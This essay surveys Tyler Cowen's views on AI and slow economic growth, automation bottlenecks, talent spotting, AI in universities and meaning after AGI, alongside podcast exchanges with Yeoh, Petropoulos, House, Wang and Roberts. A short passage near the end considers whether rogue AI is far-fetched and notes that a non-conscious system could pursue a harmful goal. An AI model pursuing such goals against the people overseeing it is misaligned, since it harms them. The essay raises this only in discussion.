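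Hellermark asked Cowen whether AI systems could solve their own bottlenecks. Cowen said they could try to "abolish humans" and leave only AI in the loop. He expects some sectors to work that way, but not most of the economy in the next 20 or 30 years. Call centres may be much more automated within ten years, but they are a small part of the economy. Elsewhere, people will still have to do physical work, persuade each other, deal with politics and take legal responsibility. He also doubts that simulations can replace experiments in most sciences in the next 20 or 30 years, and expects millions of people to work on testing AI's ideas.

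These are predictions about robots, laws and habits, and Cowen admits that no logical barrier prevents faster growth. He told Hellermark that he would raise his estimate immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI. His reply is most convincing for government and hospitals, which competitors cannot easily replace, and weaker for industries open to new companies. Cowen himself told TBPN to expect many firms with high revenue and very few employees, and such firms could drive slow rivals out of business before they adapt.

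In 2024 Cowen cited the Stanford economist Charles Jones as an expert who did not predict extremely rapid growth. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain in which the tasks that people still perform are the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on his paper. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a related paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti that suggests output will be 4% higher by 2040. The extra half percentage point of annual growth that Cowen expects, starting in 2026, would make it about 7% higher.

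But Jones also thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He supports Cowen's caution about the near future more than Cowen's expectation that the modest boost will last 30 or 40 years. Jones finished the paper before Anthropic approached him about a job, and has been there on leave since the end of June 2026.

### The economy in 2026

By the middle of 2026 AI had not visibly changed American growth. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI had so far had small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs. Productivity growth had picked up, but probably for reasons that predated generative AI. The economy had already been growing about 2.5% a year for three years, according to a San Francisco Fed report summarised in IP Carrier's *U.S. Productivity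 is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026). So growth of 2.5% would not show that Cowen was right, and an extra half a percentage point is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in growth.

Estimates of AI adoption depend on whom researchers ask. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI.

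Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives perceived larger productivity gains than the measurements showed. Cowen explains missing gains with the example of an employee who finishes a four-hour memo in ten minutes and treats the remaining time as leisure. That leisure would be a real benefit that GDP does not count. But the gap could also arise because executives overestimate what AI has done for their companies.

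Cowen told TBPN in July that he was seeing "a lot of confirmation". People kept telling him that they would have expected a model like Anthropic's Fable 5 to make the world totally different, and it had not. This is evidence against the view that good models would transform the economy within months. It is little evidence against a slow start followed by a sharp acceleration once AI can do whole jobs, because people who expect that would also have predicted a fairly normal 2026.

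AI should speed up progress first at AI companies, which have the best models and little reason to delay using them. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which is roughly what Cowen would expect. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements could both be true if AI contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed, but it is unclear from them how much AI contributed.

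### Yeoh and Petropoulos on what stays slow

In September 2026, Yeoh discussed bottlenecks with Alex Petropoulos, chief of staff at the Arq Foundation, which works to prepare Europe for powerful AI. Petropoulos predicted that AI would advance faster than anyone expects in fields where its answers are easy to verify, and more slowly in others. He thought clinical trials would remain a bottleneck, so reforming them would matter more as AI improves.

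Cowen had told Hellermark much the same. He expected AI to solve many of the great open problems in mathematics, but doubted that the solutions would raise living standards much until people turned them into useful things.

Petropoulos is looking for signs that progress will spread. Mathematicians use Lean, a programming language, to write proofs that a computer can check. Petropoulos said that algebraists had designed it to suit their own work, and that his friends in graph theory found it awkward. If AI also does well in fields that fit Lean badly, he will be more excited about the rest of science. Yeoh thought that AI could build its own version of Lean for those fields. If so, AI would be removing a bottleneck, although one much easier to remove than a drug trial.

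Yeoh was closer to Cowen on medicine. He could not see how AI would remove the need to test drugs for safety in people. He said that trials take eight to ten years on average from the first human dose, and that cutting this to six to eight years should be easy, but cutting it to one to two would be a very big jump.

Yeoh also asked what becomes scarce when intelligence is abundant. He suggested tacit knowledge, such as a carpenter's skill, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Petropoulos mentioned laboratory work and the social side of science, including the chance meetings that lead to ideas. He called recursive self-improvement overrated because people outside the labs do not know which bottlenecks remain. Yeoh agreed that people were too confident about it.

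Petropoulos wants the public to think about comparative advantage as well as bottlenecks. He argues that even if AI is better than people at everything, it will do the work where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Cowen uses the same idea to explain why he expects most jobs to change without mass unemployment, with people installing solar panels, caring for the old and running experiments. The argument depends on AI being scarce, because if another copy costs almost nothing, nobody has to choose which jobs to give it. Petropoulos expects a shortage of computing power to protect human work for a time, but he told Yeoh that it could end in five years. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the remaining work will pay well.

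Petropoulos is more worried about slow institutions than Cowen, who uses them mainly to predict growth. Petropoulos fears that economic reforms, which take five to ten years to work, will come too late to stop America and China from pushing Europe around. He recalled a saying of "Tyler" that Europeans can tell you all about porcelain, but a world run by them would have a growth rate of minus 1%. He found some hope in this, because a continent with so many bottlenecks has a lot to gain from removing them.

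Yeoh then said he had recently heard Cowen partly defend bureaucracy. As Yeoh remembered it, Cowen argued that long forms reduce some kinds of benefit fraud, because people with doubtful claims will not bother to fill them in. The forms also slow down people with honest claims. Drug trials involve a similar trade-off, since they delay good medicines to keep out dangerous ones.

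## Talent, culture and meaning when machines are intelligent

Cowen expects most people to keep working, but he thinks AI will change which abilities bring success. In his interview with Sana, he predicted that going to a good school and knowing many facts would matter much less, while initiative, charm and charisma would matter more. He also expected greater rewards for what he called a synthetic form of knowledge, which lets someone see how several AI systems could fit together in a business and then raise the money to start it.

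Sana's summary of the interview adds taste and judgment. Judgment is close to what Cowen meant by synthetic knowledge, but he didn't claim that taste will stay human. He had asked GPT why Vermeer's *The Art of Painting* is a first-rate picture, and thought the answer was probably the best he could have got from anyone. He expects that within ten years AI will make visual art that most honest observers will call beautiful, and probably music too.

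### Spotting talent before and after AI

Cowen's list resembles what he already looked for when choosing people to hire or fund. He and the venture capitalist Daniel Gross wrote *Talent*, a book on finding gifted people, which he introduced in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daniel Gross and Tyler Talk Talent* (2022). A review on the blog Nintil describes the book as a blend of academic research and the two men's personal experience.

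In a 2022 interview on The Jolly Swagman Podcast, *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce*, Cowen spoke mostly from experience about spotting talent, which he compared to judging paintings. No rule such as "choose the round ones" works, but people get better at it by looking at many pictures and discussing them. He first noticed the ability of Shruti Rajagopalan, who runs the Indian branch of his grant programme, when they talked about Indian classical music. Her taste suggested to him that she could handle very complex systems of symbols. To learn about a founder's ethics, he would ask what Obi-Wan should have told Anakin Skywalker in *Star Wars*, because a question about insider trading only gets a rehearsed answer.

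It is hard to tell how well this works. Cowen told The Jolly Swagman Podcast that he was not very sure of his ability to pick the best people, and he had known Rajagopalan for almost 15 years before she took the job. He was also confident that half an hour on Zoom would have persuaded him to fund John Keats, though that confidence may owe something to hindsight, since Keats's reputation is already secure.

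Cowen says applicants now rehearse by asking AI what he will ask them, so he constantly needs new questions. He tries to get people talking about something they care about but have not prepared, and looks for energy, determination and close attention to detail. He thinks clever people overrate IQ and therefore also misjudge what AI will do. Yet he expects AI to interview candidates better than most people can, so the interviewing skills he described in 2022 may lose some of their value.

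Cowen expects "AI maniacs", who spend hours mastering each new model, to do best. One of his examples in Marginal Revolution's *The future belongs to AI maniacs* (2026) has cameras around his house so that an AI agent can text him when he isn't drinking enough water. Another, a 15-year-old on Long Island, has terrible grades but also has a company that builds AI agents, and he asked Cowen to help him get a grant. Cowen meets such people partly because they seek him out, and he would hear less from those whose obsession came to nothing. He discloses in the column that he sits on Anthropic's economic advisory board.

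Cowen expects the main losers to be successful people who follow the rules, such as partners in law and consulting firms. He often jokes that they will have to move to Houston and manage part of an energy company for about $300,000 a year instead of well over a million. He worries about this because these people have a lot of political influence and will hate what is happening to them, not because he considers it a humanitarian disaster.

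### Teaching students to use AI

Cowen had set out his plans for universities in a January lecture, *Tyler Cowen is bullish on AI education* (University of Austin, 2026). The lecture led Russ Roberts, an economist and president of Shalem College in Israel, to question him the following month on Roberts's podcast, EconTalk (2026).

Cowen wants colleges to spend a third of all course time on using AI, because almost every job will require it. He argues that this would displace little else, since students can learn to question an AI about the *Odyssey* while they study it. Roberts expected people to learn to prompt within a year or two. Cowen replied that learning to ask better questions never ends. A student might not think to ask, for example, what Homer's world used for money, or whether the poem began as an oral work. Cowen sees the main difficulty as professors not knowing how to teach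 this. He suggested that students might teach them, since they have practised by using AI to cheat.

He thinks cheating is easy to solve but colleges are unwilling to solve it. They could make students produce 2% or 3% of their work in a locked room and compare it with the rest. If the two differed dramatically, someone would call the student in for a chat. He accepts that some people write badly when nervous, so he would not expel anyone on this evidence.

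Roberts asked what would count as cheating. A student might ask AI for a whole essay, or only to reorganise a muddled draft or fix an awkward sentence. Roberts said that much of his ability to think comes from his ability to write. Cowen agreed, and said he needs to write or talk to people to think. He would therefore give students two kinds of assignment. In one, they must use AI, and he would grade the joint product by a higher standard. In the other, they would write alone, mostly to learn to think.

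That is a reasonable division, but Cowen did not say how much writing students should do alone. Supervising two or three essays in every hundred might expose cheats without giving honest students enough practice. Reorganising a muddled draft is also one way writers discover what their argument is, so even modest help can take away some of that thinking.

Roberts was more doubtful about replacing the seminar. At Shalem, groups of up to 25 students read great books together, and some have come back from war to read the *Iliad*. He did not think a 15-week conversation with a machine could give them the same experience. Cowen proposed an experiment in which each student would take one course taught by AI, with a human coach who need not know the subject. The AI would draw up the reading list, write the quizzes and grade the papers. He had asked the Austin students whether they wanted a course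 on Tudor England, which their college did not offer, and seven or eight raised their hands. Cowen said groups could still meet for subjects that needed it, and students who missed human warmth or depth would stop enrolling.

The experiment is inexpensive, and without it students would have had no course on Tudor England. But enrolment measures what students like. Roberts wants his college to change who they are, and an 18-year-old can hardly judge beforehand whether a course will do that. Cowen still does some teaching the old way. He told his class on the history of economic thought to learn David Ricardo's model from AI, then planned to lecture on it in person and have them compare the two.

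### Life after AGI

In July 2026 Cowen spoke at Google DeepMind in London to an audience that included many philosophers. *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), the published talk, opens with the ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time, where nobody can say which plank makes it a different ship. Cowen accepts that very powerful AI is coming, but he regards progress as a continuum and doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept. On this view, life after AGI has no start date and arrives gradually over a long period.

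Cowen expects people living with intelligent machines to be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion, because they will have to rebuild every human institution. Many other accounts have them looking for something to do. He is not confident they will rebuild well. His example is Buffalo, New York, where he admires almost any building from before 1940 and finds those from after the Second World War ugly, though the country had become richer.

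Cowen expects AI to bring more leisure eventually. In the meantime, he thinks the rewards for learning to use it early are so large that people will work harder, even if they train horses or dogs for a living. He predicts years of intense effort followed by a long rest, like a more extreme version of a career and retirement, whereas economists usually assume that people prefer to spread work and leisure evenly over time. At 64, he doubts he will live to see the leisure unless AI greatly extends his life.

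He imagines that, besides running the experiments AI's ideas will need, huge numbers of people would gather data for it, and some would make a living as experimental subjects. Americans and Britons would travel the world helping countries adopt AI on their own terms. Others would argue about whether governments or AI systems should have authority. He thinks AI could conduct that debate better, but that people will not hand it over.

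Cowen expects losses as well:

- **Intellectuals.** Well-known ones will keep their audiences, but fewer young people will manage to become the next Tyler Cowen. He regrets this and admits that his regret may be selfish.
- **Clergy.** Believers will take their questions about scripture to AI. Perhaps 2% of people will use it to write sacred books of their own, and priests, rabbis and imams will have less power to stop them.
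- **London's professional class.** He imagines two-thirds of its rule-followers losing their position within 20 to 25 years.

Throughout the talk, Cowen treats being busy, living through drama and having a meaningful life as nearly the same thing. He says an 18-year-old will work hard for fear of falling behind. But fear can keep someone busy without making their life feel worthwhile. When Roberts raised work as a source of meaning in February, Cowen conceded that many people may prefer routine jobs, and his prediction fits those people less well than it fits AI researchers and restless economists.

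### Does human work keep its meaning?

Cowen also told DeepMind that AI would not always be better at producing meaning, no matter how well it solved logic problems. People care that Hegel's philosophy came from a human, and that Taylor Swift sings about love as a woman who has just married. He therefore expects philosophers and musicians to put more of themselves into their work.

The published transcript leaves out the audience's comments, according to Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026). But an earlier episode of Yeoh's podcast, *Patrick House* (2023), had raised an awkward case for Cowen. House, a neuroscientist and writer, said that he had played the board game Go about once a day throughout his adult life, but stopped after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best professionals. He had believed that great play required a sense of beauty, and AlphaGo's success without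 consciousness convinced him that it did not. He feared that AI would ruin people's hobbies, and that writing would be next.

House's own games were as human as before, but they had lost their meaning for him. He is only one player, and he noted that others now train with Go programs. House also gave an example that supports Cowen's view. A robot can easily stand on its toes for as long as its designer likes, but he did not think audiences would applaud it as they applaud a ballerina, because they know about her pain and decades of practice.

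Cowen's claim is therefore strongest where an audience can see a person doing something difficult. It is weaker for activities that people value because they seem to need a human mind, and for work where people can't tell whether a human or an AI made it. Cowen told Sana that people don't want to listen to an AI podcast, but that they can't tell when writing is by AI and will come to accept it. He has moved about two-thirds of his effort from writing to podcasts, talks and mentoring, which suggests that he doesn't trust a human byline to protect him from AI competition.

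### Yeoh on a play for robots

Yeoh tried to cheer House up, though he admitted he had no evidence for his reasons. He had spent hundreds of hours in darkrooms in the 1990s, and the first digital camera he picked up put him off photography for months or perhaps years. He later came to enjoy a different side of it. He also thinks the person who receives a work supplies part of its meaning. In theatre, he said, "the audience completes it for you". People today find cave paintings moving, though nobody knows what their makers intended.

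Yeoh's argument differs from Cowen's and can conflict with it. If viewers supply a picture's meaning, they could do so for one made by a machine. Yeoh avoids that conclusion by adding that people sense a shared humanity with the cave painters but, so far, not with robots.

House asked whether Yeoh would write a play for an audience made up only of robots. "I would probably never write for a robotic audience," Yeoh said, though he joked that a million dollars might change his mind. House asked what would happen if the robots laughed in the right places and looked at their phones when bored. Yeoh replied that such an audience would never make a mistake, whereas human audiences laugh at lines the writer thought were dull and sit silently through the jokes, and the writer learns from them what the play is. He believes even an experienced playwright can predict only about 90% of these reactions.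 He also thinks live theatre can be more powerful than cinema, and bad theatre much more painful, because a thousand people holding their breath together share an experience.

A robot that reacted unpredictably would answer the objection about mistakes, so Yeoh's case depends mainly on shared experience. Cowen, by contrast, already writes for machines. He told EconTalk that AIs are his best readers because they are patient and always understand the background. He wants them to know how he thinks, which they can do without enjoying the column.

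House's last fear was that after ten years of using a very good AI editor, he would hear its advice whenever he wrote. Yeoh saw "a kernel of truth" in this and compared it to the way dogs train their owners. He thought magazine writing aimed at a known readership might become more formulaic. But he expected there would still be room for writers like Charles Reznikoff, who made poems out of court testimony. Yeoh guessed that only a few thousand people have ever read Reznikoff.

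Yeoh recalled an argument, which he thought was Cowen's, that language models are so far removed from the evolution of animal minds that they will not become conscious, which makes rogue AI far-fetched. Yeoh leaned towards this view but was not certain. However, a lack of consciousness would not by itself make rogue AI far-fetched. House pointed out that AlphaGo beat the best players in the world without being conscious, and a system could pursue a harmful goal in the same way.

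### Silicon Valley and London

Yeoh interviewed Dan Wang in April 2026 and called Cowen "someone we're both keen on as a mentor". He mentioned Cowen's interview with Temple Grandin, the animal scientist who has written about her autism, and asked whether openness to neurodiversity helps explain Silicon Valley. Wang agreed that the Bay Area rewards, or at least tolerates, unusual minds more than Washington or London does, but he doubted that this was an untapped advantage.

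Wang was harsher about the culture of the people building AI. He thought each generation of founders had been less funny and more thin-skinned than the last. He said new billionaires ask artists what return they can expect, while rich people in New York and Los Angeles accept that they won't get the money back. Yeoh thought Silicon Valley "seems to understate" the intangible return of reputation and social capital. Wang also complained that Californians discuss AI safety as a question of whether a machine god will torture people forever, and neglect the propaganda and low-quality content that could harm people's minds now. He thought existential risk was perhaps rated correctly, though Californians probably overrate it.

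The two men spent much longer discussing how to read and write. Yeoh had recently copied out some of Wang's sentences by hand to feel how they worked, as he had done with Harold Pinter's plays to understand the pauses. He encouraged Wang to read plays aloud with friends, because each reader has to inhabit someone who "almost certainly doesn't think like yourself". These exercises are deliberately slow, because a reader who had an AI explain Pinter's pauses in seconds would miss the practice. Cowen gives much the same reason for making students write some essays alone.

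Wang sees London as Silicon Valley's opposite, rich in theatre and conversation but cynical and unable to build. He advised ambitious people in their twenties to go to San Francisco or New York. Yeoh conceded that London is "a great museum like the rest of Europe", but pointed to a cluster of ambitious people there, including many winners of Cowen's grants. He estimated that there were hundreds or low thousands of them, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands in America. Cowen's experience partly supports Yeoh. In 2022 he named southern England as one of the places where his programme finds the most talent, though he later told DeepMind that London was built on rule-followers.
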